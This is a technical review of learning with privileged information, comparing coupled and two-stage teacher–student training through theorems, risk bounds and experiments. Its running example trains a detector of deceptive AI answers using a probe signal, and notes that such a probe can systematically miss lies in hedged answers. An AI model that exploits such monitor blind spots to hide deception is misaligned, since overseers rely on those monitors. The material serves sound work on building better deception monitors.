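If a student is flexible enough to fit every trusted label exactly, the right-hand side of this inequality is zero, so teacher and student agree completely at any finite λ. All three terms are then zero for every student that fits the labels, whatever it predicts elsewhere. The objective therefore doesn't determine the student's predictions on unlabelled examples, which depend instead on the starting point, any extra penalties and when training stops. A large neural network can often memorise a few hundred labels, so λ alone might give a developer little control over it. Penalising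 the student's weights or stopping its training early would restore some of that control.

### A worked example with one flag

The hedged answers from the earlier example show what λ does. The probe flags 16% of them. Of the flagged answers, 75% are deceptive, compared with 9.5% of the unflagged ones, so 20% of all hedged answers are deceptive. Suppose all the answers are hedged, so the student has to learn only one number, the rate of deception. The teacher learns two rates, one for flagged answers and one for unflagged answers.

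The developer has 10,000 answers without expert verdicts and another 200 with them. The probe flags 1,600 of the 10,000 but, by chance, only 24 of the 200. The experts judge 18 of those 24 deceptive, along with 17 of the 176 unflagged answers. A student trained only on the verdicts learns a deception rate of 35/200, or 17.5%, which is too low because the sample contains too few flagged answers. Two-stage training corrects for this by having the teacher score all 10,000 answers, giving 75% to flagged ones and 9.7% to unflagged ones. A student trained on those scores learns a rate of 20.1%.

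For this small case we can solve the coupled objective exactly. The student's prediction is a weighted average of the experts' rates for flagged and unflagged answers. The weight of each group depends on its number of trusted labels, nᵢ, and its number of unlabelled examples, mᵢ:

```
weight of group i  =  nᵢ  +  λ·nᵢ·mᵢ / (λ·nᵢ + mᵢ)
```

The first part is the weight of the trusted labels, and the second is the weight of the pseudo-labels, which is always smaller than λ·nᵢ. At λ = 1, therefore, the 10,000 pseudo-labels count for less than another 200 trusted labels would.

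For comparison, suppose that 20% of answers were deceptive whether flagged or not. By chance, the experts find 9 deceptive answers among the 24 flagged ones and 31 among the other 176. The verdicts alone now give the correct rate of exactly 20%, but the teacher learns the difference between the two groups as if it were real.

| Student's learned rate (true rate 20%) | Trusted labels only | λ = 1 | λ = 50 | λ = 1,000 | Two-stage |
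|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative flag | 17.5% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| Useless flag | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 20.7% | 20.8% |

In both rows, the student ends up almost where the trusted labels alone would put it when λ = 1, and slightly less than halfway from there to the two-stage result when λ = 50. The natural scale for λ is m/n, which is 50 here, so a value that looks moderate may in practice give the signal almost no effect.

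The same formula produces both rows. Coupled training reduces the influence of the useless flag and the informative flag by the same proportion. A large λ is best in the first row and a small λ is best in the second, but the algorithm cannot determine which row applies without further evidence from trusted labels.

### What happens with unlimited data

Theorem 2.1 in the paper describes the solution when the data are unlimited but the terms of the objective keep their relative weights. As before, f₀ is the best possible prediction from X, g₀ is the best possible prediction from X and W, and N = n + m. If both model classes are flexible enough, the best student for a given teacher and the best teacher for a given student are

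```
f  =  (n/N)·f₀  +  (m/N)·(average of g given X)

g  =  (m·f  +  n·λ·g₀) / (m + n·λ)
```

If the student's class contains f₀ and the teacher's class contains both f₀ and g₀, then the optimum is

```
f*  =  f₀

g*  =  (m·f₀  +  n·λ·g₀) / (m + n·λ)
```

The best teacher is a mixture of the student's target, f₀, and the full-information prediction, g₀, in proportions set by λ. The best student is the same for every λ, because averaging g₀ over W gives f₀, and so does averaging any mixture of the two.

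In the earlier example, the correct score was 20% for a plain answer whose flag is unknown and 82% for a flagged plain answer. With 200 trusted labels and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the best coupled teacher scores flagged plain answers at about 21% when λ = 1, 51% when λ = 50 and 79% when λ = 1,000. The first two scores would be much too low if used to judge flagged answers, but they still work as pseudo-labels because the scores for unflagged answers shift in the opposite direction. A developer who wants a good detector that uses W should therefore train one separately rather than reuse the coupled teacher.

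The theorem implies that coupling can help only when data is limited. With unlimited data and adequate model classes, two-stage training and training on trusted labels alone both reach f₀. Coupling changes how chance errors in a small set of trusted labels pass through the teacher to the student. It cannot correct bias in the trusted labels, because those labels define f₀ and g₀.

The two equations also show how quickly the alternating steps remove an error in the starting teacher. Each round multiplies the student's remaining error by m²/(N·(m + nλ)). With the sample sizes above, that factor is 0.96 at λ = 1 and 0.49 at λ = 50. If the algorithm started from a two-stage teacher and stopped after 15 rounds at λ = 1, the student would still have more than half of the original pseudo-label error. Solving for both models at once, which is possible when they are linear, avoids this.

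### What the model classes have to contain

The conditions in Theorem 2.1 matter most for the teacher. For linear models, the same equations give a somewhat stronger result than the theorem. If the teacher uses every feature that the student uses, then for every λ above zero the best student is the closest linear approximation to f₀, even when neither class contains the true function. For example, a missing interaction in the teacher's model would not bias the student.

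A small λ is a cautious setting only if the teacher can reproduce whatever the student predicts, and a teacher that doesn't receive X may not be able to. Suppose that 30% of plain answers and 10% of hedged answers are deceptive, that the probe has the same error rates as before, and that the teacher receives only the flag. The student has the information to distinguish plain answers from hedged ones, but the agreement term rewards it for matching a teacher that doesn't, and with 10,000 unlabelled examples that term dominates. As λ approaches zero, the student estimates deception rates of about 20.2% for plain answers and 19.8% for hedged ones. Two-stage training with the same teacher would do much better, at 27.7% and 12.3%.

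### The risk bound

The main result for finite data, Theorem 2.7, limits the student's expected squared distance from f₀:

```
expected (f − f₀)²   ≤   [ C·B²·(λ + 1)·K / N  +  2·Δ ] / γ

where   γ  =  1  −  ρ² · m² / (N·(m + n·λ))
```

Here C is a universal constant, and B bounds the size of all labels and predictions. K measures the combined complexity of the two model classes, as the logarithm of the number of student–teacher pairs needed to approximate every possible pair closely on N examples. Δ is the training objective of the fitted pair minus that of the ideal pair (f*, g*), averaged over training sets. If the fitted pair exactly minimises the objective on its training data, Δ is zero or negative and can be dropped.

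The remaining quantity, the correlation score ρ, measures how closely the student's errors line up with the teacher's. Each model's error is its distance from its own ideal, f* or g*. A score of 1 means one model's errors are always a fixed multiple of the other's, and 0 means they don't overlap on average.

The score enters the bound through the agreement term. The proof shows that the pair's excess loss, meaning the amount by which its expected objective exceeds the minimum, is at least

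```
(student error)²  +  ((m + nλ)/N)·(teacher error)²  −  2·(m/N)·(overlap of the two errors)
```

If both models overestimate by the same amount on the same examples, they still agree, so the agreement term doesn't change and only the trusted labels help to limit the error. If their errors don't overlap, the student's mistakes increase the disagreement, and all N examples help to limit them. The divisor γ expresses this difference, falling from 1 when ρ = 0 to n/N when ρ = 1 and λ = 0.

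The table shows the divisor for n = 200 and m = 10,000. The last column, γN/(λ + 1), replaces the sample size in the bound, so we can compare it with the 200 examples available to labelled-only training.

| λ | ρ | γ | γN/(λ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.039 | 198 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 3,874 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 175 |

The first row is labelled-only training, in which the teacher copies the student, so their errors are identical. At λ = 1 and a score of 0.5, the bound improves as much as it would with nearly twenty times as many trusted labels. If the score stays at 1, the bound gets slightly worse, because the larger divisor doesn't offset the factor of λ + 1 in the numerator.

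At λ = 50 the bound is worse than for labelled-only training, even with a low correlation score, because the factor λ + 1 has reached N/n and no value of ρ can compensate. The bound becomes useless as λ increases further towards two-stage training. But two-stage training can work very well, and in the example with the informative flag the best results came from values of λ far above 50. The theorem therefore can't explain the gains from a strong signal at large λ.

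Useless features in W weaken the guarantee even when coupling keeps them from affecting the student, because they increase the complexity K. In Xia and Wainwright's simulation with 50 nuisance dimensions, the student had 21 weights and the teacher 72. K grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so counting both models makes it about 4.4 times as large as counting the student alone. The 3,874 in the third row would then be equivalent to about 870.

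### Interpreting the correlation score

The correlation score ρ is related to the pseudo-label defect. Shi and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most the share of the teacher's squared error that can be predicted from X. For the raw probe flags in the plain-and-hedged example, that share was about 8%. A coupled teacher with the same share would score at most 0.28.

This differs from Xia and Wainwright's two-stage bound, which adds the absolute size of the defect to the student's error. In the coupled bound, the defect matters only as a fraction of the teacher's total error. Shi and colleagues argue that their bound therefore loosens more gradually as the teacher gets worse. A poor teacher does the student little harm if most of its errors can't be predicted from X.

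A fraction can also mislead in the other direction, because it doesn't measure the size of the errors. If X fully determines W, as it may for a probe on a fixed model, then all of the teacher's error is predictable from X, and the inequality allows a score of 1 however accurate the teacher is. The two-stage bound would still take a small defect into account.

The score ρ also depends on how much unlabelled data the developer has. If ρ stayed at 0.5 while the developer collected more and more unlabelled examples, the bound would fall towards zero, which would mean that 200 noisy labels were enough to learn f₀ perfectly. No method can do that if Y remains uncertain given both X and W. The score must therefore approach 1 as the amount of unlabelled data grows and the set of trusted labels stays fixed. The third row of the table illustrates the formula but does not predict what a developer would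 get.

### A greedy version for many features

When X and W have many features, Shi and colleagues build both models from dictionaries, which are long lists of simple candidate functions. Each round adds to the student the candidate that most improves the objective and refits the student's weights, then does the same for the teacher. With 2,048 candidates in each dictionary, a round considers 4,096 options, while a search over pairs would consider about 4.2 million. Theorem 3.1 shows that after k rounds the training objective exceeds that of any other pair built from the dictionaries by at most a constant times

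```
max(1, λ) · (total size of the other pair's weights)² · log(k + 1) / k
```

This guarantee is about optimisation, and it has to go into the risk bound as Δ to give a result for new examples. More rounds reduce Δ but increase K, which grows roughly in proportion to k. Ignoring constants, these effects balance at about √N rounds, or about 100 for 10,200 examples, and the bound then shrinks at about 1/√N instead of 1/N.

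### What the theorems leave unproved

The theorems are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract, which presents joint training as a way for the deployed model to benefit from W "only when it actually helps". None of them shows that the coupled student always beats one trained on the trusted labels, or that it always beats a two-stage student. The risk bound is an upper limit on error, so a method with a smaller bound than another could still have the larger error.

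The factors λ + 1 and K can make the bound for coupled training much worse than the bound for labelled-only training, as the last row of the table shows. Shi and colleagues point out that 1/(γN) is never larger than 1/n, so the dependence on sample size is never worse than with labelled data alone, but that comparison leaves out both factors.

The theory also doesn't compare coupled training with a two-stage teacher with its own penalty on large weights. Since the agreement term penalizes the teacher's correction, part of coupled training's advantage over an unregularized teacher could come from regularization that a developer can add without coupling.

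The risk bound covers squared loss with convex model classes that contain the true functions, but not classification with cross-entropy. In the paper's classification version, the student's step uses the teacher's probabilities as the target, and the teacher's step uses the student's. Cross-entropy changes when the prediction and the target swap places, so the two steps no longer minimise the same function, and the argument that the objective never rises fails.

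The paper leaves three cases to future work: misspecified models, distribution shift, and unlabelled examples that lack W. Distribution shift would occur, for example, if the trusted labels over-represented one kind of answer or if the deployed model received inputs unlike those in training.

Provodin and colleagues argue that there is little theoretical justification for when learning with privileged information should work. The coupled bound partly answers this objection by stating a condition under which unlabelled examples with W improve the guarantee. But the condition concerns the correlation score, which a developer can't compute without knowing the student's and teacher's distances from f* and g*, the functions that training is meant to find. Shi and colleagues use the score only in their analysis and suggest a practical substitute as future work.

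### Choosing λ with trusted labels

In practice, protection against a bad signal depends on choosing λ well. Shi and colleagues choose it by cross-validation on the trusted labels. They set aside part of the labels, train a coupled student at each candidate λ on the remaining labels and the unlabelled examples, and measure its error on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part, keep the λ with the lowest average error, and refit on all the labels. If W is misleading, this procedure should select a small λ.

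In *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, Su, Zhou and Huang (2026) prove a guarantee for a similar kind of selection. Their method first fits a teacher to the trusted labels, then trains several students, each giving a different weight to the pseudo-labels. One student ignores the pseudo-labels entirely. The method uses a separate set of trusted labels to choose which student to keep. If the number of students is fixed and the two sets of trusted labels are of similar size, the chosen student's error shrinks at least as fast as the rate they establish for labelled-only training. The guarantee covers only the rate, so the chosen student can still do somewhat worse than labelled-only training on a particular dataset.

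Selection proofs of this kind mostly treat the candidates as given. A similar result should therefore hold for coupled students trained at different values of λ, if the candidates include a labelled-only student and none of them trained on the labels used to choose among them. This is an inference, and Shi and colleagues do not prove such a result for their cross-validation.

Using held-out labels to choose between predictors can itself add error. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (Zhou, 2026) studies a developer who has a fixed predictor and a few labels, and who must decide whether to use a correction learned from those labels. Held-out labels decide between the original predictor and the corrected one. Zhou proves that the result is almost as good as the better of the two, with an added error proportional to 1/n. In a simulation with 20 labels and an original predictor that was already perfect,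 always using the correction gave a mean squared error of 0.0335. Selection reduced this to 0.0027, but it chose the original predictor in only 65% of runs. In coupled training, the baseline would be the labelled-only student rather than an existing predictor.

Zhou limits the choice to two candidates because tuning a continuous weight on scarce held-out data can be unstable. Choosing λ from a long list of values raises the same concern. In the example with the informative flag, the labelled-only student learned a rate of 17.5% and the two-stage student 20.1%, against a true rate of 20%. Their expected squared errors differ by about 0.0006, but the difference on a single held-out answer typically varies by about 0.02. Telling the two students apart at two standard errors would take roughly 4,300 held-out verdicts, and the developer has 200 verdicts in total.

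Choosing the wrong λ does little harm when the candidates are this close, but the possible gain is just as small. In the paper's bank marketing experiment, which also had 200 trusted labels, not picking the best λ added an average of 0.00125 to that experiment's error measure, slightly more than the average gain of 0.0011 over labelled-only training.

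## How two-stage and joint training compare in experiments

Shi and colleagues tested coupled training on two real prediction tasks, on X-ray images with an artificial signal, and in simulations. In the largest test, which used data from a bank's telephone campaigns, two-stage training produced a worse student than training on the trusted labels alone, while coupled training produced a slightly better one.

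### The bank marketing experiment

The task was to predict whether a client would subscribe to a term deposit, which happened in 11.3% of the 41,188 examples. The deployable input X described the client, the timing and type of contact, and the state of the economy. The training-only signal W was the length of the sales call and three facts about earlier campaigns: how often the bank had contacted the client, how long ago, and with what result. A bank can't know the length of a call before making it, but it would know the other three, so the division into X and W is partly artificial.

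Shi and colleagues ran the experiment on 26 random splits of the data. In each split, they held out 20% for testing, kept the labels of 200 training examples, only 23 of which were subscribers, and used another 10,000 examples without labels. To imitate an unreliable signal, they corrupted W in the training data by shuffling its values in 35% of the rows, dropping 10% of the values at random, and adding noise.

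They compared the methods by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), where lower is better.

| Method | Mean Brier score | 95% interval | Splits in which coupled training did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 0.0893 | 0.0888–0.0897 | 22 of 26 |
| Two-stage | 0.0928 | 0.0918–0.0939 | 26 of 26 |
| Generalized distillation | 0.0907 | 0.0894–0.0921 | 22 of 26 |
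| SVM+ | 0.1470 | 0.1221–0.1720 | 26 of 26 |
| Coupled | 0.0881 | 0.0874–0.0889 | – |

A model that predicted 11.3% for every client would score about 0.100. The labelled-only student improved on that by 11%, the coupled student by 12%, and the two-stage student by 7%. Coupled training's average gain over labelled-only training was small but fairly consistent, at 0.0011. If the two methods were equally good and the splits were independent, coupled training would win 22 or more of the 26 splits about once in 3,700 attempts. But all the splits come from one dataset, so the count is weak evidence about other tasks.

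The loss from imperfect choices of λ averaged 0.00125, but the median was only 0.0005, so a few bad choices accounted for much of the total.

SVM+ scored worse than a constant prediction. It doesn't use the unlabelled examples, and Shi and colleagues had to convert its outputs into probabilities with only 200 labels. A poor conversion can ruin the Brier score of a classifier that ranks clients well, so we can't tell from this result whether SVM+ made good use of W.

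### Did joint fitting produce the gain?

The comparison with generalized distillation was uneven. Cross-validation could set λ as low as 0.0001, which effectively turns the signal off. In the distillation baseline, each unlabelled example had a weight of either 0.5 or 1, so the 10,000 pseudo-labels together had at least 25 times the weight of the 200 trusted labels. Cross-validation therefore could not discard the pseudo-labels from a bad teacher.

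Coupled training beat distillation by 0.0026, and about half of that advantage might disappear if distillation could set the weight on its pseudo-labels to zero. Distillation trailed labelled-only training by 0.0014, which a zero weight might have recovered. A zero weight can't explain the rest, because it only reproduces labelled-only training. A frozen teacher might still have matched the coupled result with a small weight on its pseudo-labels, such as 0.01, but the grid included neither zero nor small weights.

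The penalties on large weights also complicate the comparison. In both coupled and two-stage training, the penalty was 300 for the student and 0.01 for the teacher. The distillation baseline's teacher penalty was at most 0.03. With such a weak penalty, a two-stage teacher could overfit its weights on X as well as those on W, and the student would copy the result. Two-stage training might have done worse than labelled-only training even if the teacher had never seen W.

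The student's own penalty does little to prevent this, because a fixed penalty has less effect as the number of examples grows. For a single standardized feature unrelated to the others, a penalty of 300 shrinks the weight to 40% of its unpenalized value with 200 examples, but only to 97% with 10,200. When λ is near zero, a coupled student's weights shrink strongly, because the teacher's predictions then just copy the student's. The shrinkage weakens as λ rises, so cross-validating λ tunes the student's shrinkage as well as the influence of W. This follows from the objective, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain it explains.

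A fairer test would give two-stage training the same freedom. The developer would fit a teacher, freeze it, and use cross-validation to choose the teacher's penalty from a wide range and the weight on its pseudo-labels from values between 0 and 1, including zero and many small values. The method of Su, Zhou and Huang, described in the previous section, already chooses the pseudo-label weight this way. The developer would also tune the labelled-only student's penalty. If coupled training still did better on the same splits, the most likely explanation would be that refitting the teacher to the student helps.

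The developer could also repeat coupled training with the values of W shuffled among the examples. Any gain that remained could not come from information in W.

Even a clear advantage for coupled training on this dataset would not show how it handles systematic errors, because the corrupted rows were chosen at random and a client's X did not predict where W was wrong. A probe that misses lies in hedged answers makes errors that depend on X, and those are the errors a student can learn. None of the artificial signals in Shi and colleagues' experiments had errors of that kind. Their results support the claim that coupled training limits overfitting to a noisy signal, but they are much weaker evidence that it protects a student from a signal whose errors are consistently in one direction.

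### Parkinson's disease, simulations and X-rays

The second real task was predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. X contained age, sex, time and basic measures of how unsteady the voice was, and W contained nine acoustic measures that are more complex and are reliable mainly in controlled recordings. Shi and colleagues used random forests for both models, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each patient contributed several recordings, so the test set contained only patients who did not appear in training.

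On the one split reported in full, the mean squared error was 77.34 for labelled-only training, 83.32 for two-stage training and 72.60 for coupled training, with λ = 3 chosen by cross-validation. The corresponding root-mean-square errors were 8.8, 9.1 and 8.5 points on the severity scale. Coupled training beat both alternatives in six of eight splits, including this one. If it were only as good as a single alternative and each split were a coin toss, it would still beat that alternative in at least six of eight splits about 14% of the time.

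The dataset covers only 42 people, so a 10% test set contains four or five, and one unusual patient can change the result. Shi and colleagues call the variance between splits high and therefore report a single split instead of an average, so the typical size of the gain is unknown. The experiment is at least consistent with the bank result, since two-stage training again did worse than training on the trusted labels alone.

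The simulations give the clearest picture of when W helps, because Shi and colleagues knew the true f₀ and could measure each student's distance from it. The outcome was

```
Y  =  (weighted sum of X)  +  α · (weighted sum of H)  +  noise
```

where H is a hidden set of three factors, independent of X. The signal W contained three numbers that mixed H with X, plus a varying number of irrelevant ones. Each training set had 100 trusted labels and 20,000 unlabelled examples, and cross-validation on the trusted labels chose λ. As α rose, the coupled student improved. As the number of irrelevant dimensions grew, the coupled student's error stayed fairly stable, while two-stage training could get worse. In a separate series with only 40 trusted labels, the coupled student improved as the amount of unlabelled data increased.

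These results broadly agree with the linear theory. With ten features in X and no irrelevant dimensions, the formula from Yang and colleagues implies that unpenalized two-stage training beats labelled-only training once the variance H adds to Y exceeds about 3.5% of the noise variance. With 50 irrelevant dimensions, the threshold rises to about 150%. A developer who knew how strong the signal was could choose between the two methods without coupling. Coupled training is useful if a developer without that knowledge can use cross-validation to reach a similar choice or a better intermediate between the two.

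Two further experiments are weaker evidence because Shi and colleagues compared test results across a range of λ values instead of choosing λ in advance. One was a simulated classification task with 50 trusted labels, 3,000 unlabelled examples, five features in X and 40 in W, so the teacher had almost as many weights as labels. Averaged over five runs, the coupled student did best near λ = 5, where its error was slightly below that of labelled-only training. Two-stage training did worse than both. The best of 14 values on the test data will tend to look better than one a developer could have picked without seeing the test results.

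The other used PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-ray images, with 100 trusted labels and 2,000 unlabelled images. The first of the 18 numbers in W was the true label plus random noise, and the other 17 were random combinations of the pixels. A threshold on the first number would recover the true label about 95% of the time. For many values of λ, the greedy version of coupled training had a higher AUROC than both labelled-only and two-stage training. At some of those values, its linear student also beat convolutional neural networks, which are designed for images.

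It is hard to credit coupling for that result. The greedy algorithm used the coupled objective only to select the student's features. Shi and colleagues then set the final weights in a two-stage procedure, refitting the student to pseudo-labels from an ordinary teacher trained only on the trusted labels. The linear and kernel baselines had no feature selection step, and with 784 pixels and 100 labels, selecting a small set of features could help even without coupling. The experiment also used a single split of the data.

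### Does privileged information transfer at all?

All these comparisons assume that a student can benefit from a signal it never receives. The early evidence for this came largely from small simulations. Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four, each with 200 training examples, 50 features in X and 100 repetitions. The results for the exact distance and the clean copy appeared earlier. Across all four simulations, the teacher's accuracy predicted little about the student's gain.

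| What W contained | Teacher's accuracy | Student without W | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Clean copy of a noisy input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the two successful cases, W was a simple function of X, and with it the teacher had to estimate weights for only one or three numbers, while a student working alone had to estimate weights for 50. In the last simulation, the relevant features changed at random from one example to the next and could not be inferred from X, so the student could not reproduce the teacher's reasoning on a new example.

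Lopez-Paz and colleagues also distilled a teacher trained on full-size images of handwritten digits into a student trained on 7-by-7-pixel versions. Distillation improved the student with both 300 and 500 training examples, but by less with 500. In a third kind of test, the student predicted the forces at seven joints of a robot arm from 21 measurements, while the teacher predicted each force from the other six. The student matched the teacher's accuracy when the temperature was well chosen.

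Provodin and colleagues repeated these experiments with more data and longer training. In the distance simulation, the student's lead had disappeared by 2,000 examples. That result by itself doesn't refute the idea of transfer, because a student with 50 weights can learn the boundary well from 2,000 labeled examples, so even an excellent signal can add little. A developer with 200 expert verdicts is in the range where the simulation did show a gain.

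Their placebo tests are more damaging. For the robot arm, Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher's predictions with zeros, which carry no information from W. They ran a similar test on marginalization with weight sharing, a method that trains one network with two outputs that rely on the same internal features. One output receives W during training, and only the other is deployed. They replaced W with zeros, which kept the network's altered design but removed the signal.

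Provodin and colleagues conclude from these tests that improvements attributed to privileged information often come from dataset anomalies or changes in model design. Their criticism also covers marginalization with weight sharing, which is closer to joint training than to the two-stage recipe because a single training run shapes both outputs. Fitting the models together therefore doesn't exempt a method from the criticism. The experiments on coupled training had no comparable placebo, but the shuffled-W test suggested above would supply one.

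An example from linear regression supports their suspicion that much of the benefit comes from unlabelled examples. Suppose a developer fits a teacher to X and W by ordinary least squares, then uses the same method to fit a student, which sees only X, to the teacher's predictions on the same examples. The teacher's errors on those examples are uncorrelated with every feature in X, so the student is identical to one trained directly on the labels. Without unlabelled examples, W therefore doesn't improve the student in this case, however informative it is.

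No direct reply to the critique seems to have appeared. The closest thing to one is an earlier study of search ranking by Yang and colleagues. It included a control called self-distillation, in which the teacher sees only X. Comparing this control with a teacher that sees both X and W separates the effect of the signal from the effect of distillation itself.

They measured ranking quality by NDCG@8, which is 1 when the most relevant documents fill the top eight places in the best order. On the Yahoo dataset, the score was 0.517 without distillation, 0.522 with self-distillation and 0.566 with the privileged teacher. On Istella, the scores were 0.402, 0.402 and 0.417 in the same order, and on Microsoft's Web30k they were 0.241, 0.241 and 0.252. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from giving the teacher W.

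Yang and colleagues chose the features most correlated with the label as the privileged ones, which favours a strong signal. They also evaluated each model at the training step where it scored best on the test data, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic for all the methods. The gaps on Yahoo and Istella are several times larger than the variation between runs, so these weaknesses are unlikely to account for them.

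Differences in how much unlabelled data each setting offers help reconcile the two bodies of evidence. In Yang and colleagues' data, fewer than one search in ten contained a positive label, and they treated the rest as unlabelled examples with W attached. When they made positive labels scarcer, the privileged teacher's advantage over self-distillation grew. Two-stage theory predicts a gain in this situation, which is also when a developer with few expert verdicts would use a probe. Provodin and colleagues' failures are a good reason to demand a placebo in any new application, but they don't show that W is useless when labels are this scarce.

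### Why a better teacher may not help

Yang and colleagues' test on Amazon's search data shows that a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it helps a student. The scores below are NDCG@8 for predicting purchases, relative to a model trained without distillation.

| Signal given to the teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-distillation) | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
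| Whether the shopper clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the shopper added it to the basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

Adding position improved the teacher's score by 18% and adding clicks more than doubled it, but the students of these two teachers did almost equally well. About a third of each student's improvement also appeared when the teacher had no privileged signal, so distillation itself contributed more here than on the public datasets. The differences among the three students trained with privileged signals are too small to show that a stronger signal does harm, but they do show that most of what made the best teachers accurate did not pass to any student. A student that averaged the predictions of all three teachers did best, at 1.112.

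In a more controlled test, Yang and colleagues built an artificial signal and varied how closely it agreed with the label. As agreement increased up to an exact match, the student's gain rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to variance, arguing that a teacher with a nearly perfect signal reproduces even the noise in the labels. But their linear formula doesn't predict a fall. In the formula, if the number of features in W stays fixed and there are plenty of unlabelled examples, explaining more of the variance in Y always reduces the student's error.

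The way Yang and colleagues built the ranking data may be a better explanation. In a search without positive labels, a signal identical to the label is zero for every document, so the teacher has little basis for ranking them. A looser signal also marks some moderately relevant documents, and the student can learn from the differences. This is an inference, but another of their tests is consistent with it. When they treated the zeros in searches without positives as informative labels during training, the students did worse on all three public datasets.

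For a safety probe, a similar mistake would be to choose the signal that best predicts the expert's yes-or-no verdict without checking what it adds on conversations the expert hasn't reviewed. A student model could learn more from a signal that distinguishes degrees of evasiveness than from one that reproduces a rare "deceptive" label, even if the first signal predicts that label less well. None of these experiments tested this on deception.

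Recent work on language models has also found that a more accurate teacher is not always more useful. *VC-OPD* (2026) compares four kinds of privileged information for a model that answers questions about images: the reasoning, the answer, a general caption, and a visual cue chosen for the question. The teacher's score with each kind did not directly determine how much the student learned. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that received only a maths question sometimes referred to "the given solution", a phrase that makes sense only for a teacher that also received the solution.

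*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a partly different result, in which the signal's information content was the strongest predictor of successful transfer. Students still learned most easily from useful signals that left the teacher's predictions close to their own.

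## Other ways to limit what a student takes from a faulty signal

Coupled training assumes that the trusted labels are right and that the teacher may rely too much on W. Some methods assume that many of the labels are wrong. In these methods, W describes how each label was produced, such as who gave it and how long they took, which helps explain the mistakes. Other methods keep a separate teacher but give it less weight on examples where it seems unreliable.

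### TRAM: fitting wrong labels through W

A large neural network trained for long enough will fit both right and wrong labels. When nothing in X explains a wrong label, the network has to memorise that example, which distorts the features it uses for all the others. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRAM, a method that lets the network fit such labels through W instead.

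TRAM trains one network. Its shared layers turn X into features, and two heads, each a small set of final layers, make predictions from those features. Each training step works as follows:

1. The shared layers compute features from X.
2. One head receives the features and W and predicts the label. Its loss updates both the head and the shared layers.
3. The other head receives only the features and predicts the same label. Its loss updates that head alone, because a stopped gradient keeps the correction from reaching the shared layers.

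After training, the developer deploys the shared layers with the head that never saw W.

Suppose one reviewer labels answers at random, and W includes the reviewer's identity. The head that receives W can learn to ignore the text whenever that reviewer gave the label, so those labels stop changing the shared layers. If W is detailed enough to identify individual examples, the head can also memorise their wrong labels from W.

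The deployed head still trains on every label, including wrong ones, so it learns the average label for a given X. TRAM can therefore make the head memorise fewer individual mistakes, but the head still learns mistakes that X predicts. For example, if reviewers often miss lies in hedged answers, the head learns to miss them too.

This limit is behind a dispute about whether TRAM works. TRAM is the weight-sharing method from Provodin and colleagues' placebo test, in which zeros worked as well as the real W. In a simulation by Collier and colleagues, 70% of the labels followed a sine curve and 30% were random numbers centred on zero, with W marking the random ones, so the average label was 0.7 times the sine curve. TRAM's features allowed a nearly perfect fit to that average after short training, while features learned without W did not. Provodin and colleagues object that the goal should have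 been the sine curve itself, which TRAM doesn't recover. They also found that a network without W reaches the same average if it trains for longer.

TRAM's gains on real images were modest. Collier and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs relabelled by people, and kept labels that were right about 79% of the time. TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%, and so did distilling a teacher that had never seen W into a student. Combining TRAM with distillation gave 71.8%. On a relabelled version of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, TRAM raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5%. The gain shrank to 0.3 points when the network had a quarter of the parameters, and so less capacity to memorise mistakes.

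Provodin and colleagues tested TRAM on four real datasets. On one, where the task is to predict smoking and drinking from medical records, TRAM lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 66.5%. In all four, W held facts such as clicks or income rather than information about who had labelled what. The results show that TRAM isn't a general way to use privileged information, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works for its intended use.

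### When the shortcut helps and when it does harm

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, tested which kinds of W make TRAM work. They trained on noisy labels and measured accuracy against correct labels. For each dataset, they compared the original W with three artificial versions: a flag marking wrong labels, the training label, and the training label only where it was wrong.

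| Dataset (share of labels that are right) | No W | Original W | Flag for wrong labels | Label itself | Label only where wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (35%) | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N (60%) | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N (60%) | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-PI (16%) | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

The original W helped on CIFAR-10H, where it described the person who gave each label, and on ImageNet-PI, where image classifiers supplied the labels and W included their confidence. It did not help on CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N, where W consisted of averages over batches of images and so contained little information about any one label.

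When W was the label itself, TRAM did worse than training without W on all four datasets. The head with access to W could copy every label, including the correct ones, so training did little to make the shared layers learn from the images. TRAM did best when W let the head copy only the wrong labels. A developer can't build that version of W in practice, because it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

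Two-stage distillation was less sensitive to this problem, because a teacher that copies its labels mostly passes those same labels to the student. Using the label as W changed accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N compared with distillation without W. It lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10H and 11 on ImageNet-PI.

This suggests that a probe score that closely predicts the reviewer's verdict could be a good input for a separate teacher but a bad one for TRAM. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned image labels.

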